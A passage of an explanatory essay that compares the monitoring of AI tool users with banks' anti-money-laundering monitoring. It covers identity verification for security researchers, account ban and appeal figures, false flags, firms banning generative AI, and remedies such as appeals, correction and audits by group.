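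Providers have started to let some specialists verify their identity. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security professionals in which firms can also apply for a whole team. The company warned that its systems could mistake legitimate security work for misuse and route it to a less capable model. Verification helps a bank's security team more than an independent researcher, because the team has an employer to vouch for it. Anyone who verifies must also hand over identity documents to do work that was already legal. An unauthorized person could still gain access to a verified account, so the provider has to keep monitoring it.

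Few providers publish figures on appeals. Anthropic reported that it banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals, and reversed about 1,700 bans. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded, and the company reversed about one ban in 850. The low reversal rate could mean that the bans were very accurate, or that the appeals process missed many mistakes. Most banned users never appealed, and many may have been spammers who opened new accounts instead.

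A wrongly flagged customer may not get an account back even after an outside investigation clears them. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after its software flagged photos of his young son that he had taken for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. He lost his email, phone number and years of photos.

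### Firms that ban the tools

A firm can also drop an AI tool because monitoring it costs more than the tool seems to be worth, just as a bank can drop a money-transfer firm. In a Cisco survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals, published in January 2024, 27% said their organization had banned generative AI at least temporarily. The survey linked the bans to worries about privacy and security, and did not measure how many firms were avoiding the cost of monitoring. The reported blocks at JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs do not establish that motive either.

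A ban has effects similar to those of de-risking. Careful employees lose a useful tool, and some less careful ones move to personal accounts that the firm cannot log. A narrower restriction may cost little more to supervise than a ban. For example, a hospital could let staff use an assistant for rotas and general questions on a system with no access to patient records.

### What remedies cost

| Remedy | Bank customers | AI users | Cost |
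|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The transactions that concerned the bank, but not whether a SAR exists | The flagged prompt and the rule it set off | Can warn a launderer or data thief; detailed reasons help people evade a rule |
| Appeal | A second person reviews a freeze or closure | The same, before discipline or a permanent ban | Staff time; guilty people appeal too |
| Correction | Dispute an entry with ChexSystems; no right to correct a SAR | Remove unfounded alerts from staff files and training data | The firm must trace where it sent or copied the record |
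| Audit by group | Compare alerts across destinations, businesses or communities | Compare alerts across teams, languages and jobs | Needs sensitive data and enough cases |

Telling people why they were flagged does much less harm in AI monitoring than in anti-money-laundering monitoring. An employee who pasted a client's details into a prompt already knows what the prompt contained, and telling them immediately may stop them from doing it again. A firm that suspects deliberate theft may need to stay silent for a few weeks to collect evidence, but it can set a date by which it must tell the employee, whereas SAR secrecy has no end date.

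Appeals may need fewer staff than firms fear. If a bank closes 10,000 accounts a year over suspicious activity, one customer in five appeals, and each appeal takes three hours, the bank needs about four full-time reviewers. Making the second review independent is harder. A reviewer who sees only the original alert and the same limited information will usually reach the same decision. Customers should be able to submit evidence such as an invoice or a contract, and to use their money for rent and food while they wait for the result.

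Correction matters because a false flag can outlast the decision it led to. US consumer law lets people dispute errors in their ChexSystems records, which the company usually has to investigate within 30 days, but it doesn't let them correct the bank's own suspicion. An employer that clears a member of staff should also correct the false label in any data it uses to train its monitor.

Audits can find unfairness that no individual customer could prove. Suppose a bank raises 5,000 alerts about customers who send money to Somalia and 5,000 about other customers. If 2% of the first group's alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR) and 6% of the second group's do, the bank is probably flagging the first group on weaker grounds. But if its analysts are more suspicious of Somali names, they will file more SARs on the first group and the gap will shrink, so someone should reread a sample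 of cases with the names removed.

Software that reads text can also make far more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. In 2023 Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven programs that try to detect AI-written text. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American schoolchildren. Those programs are old and had a different purpose, but a prompt monitor could have a similar fault. A bank could check for this without collecting data on anyone's nationality or first language, by having staff in several countries write the same harmless requests in their own words.
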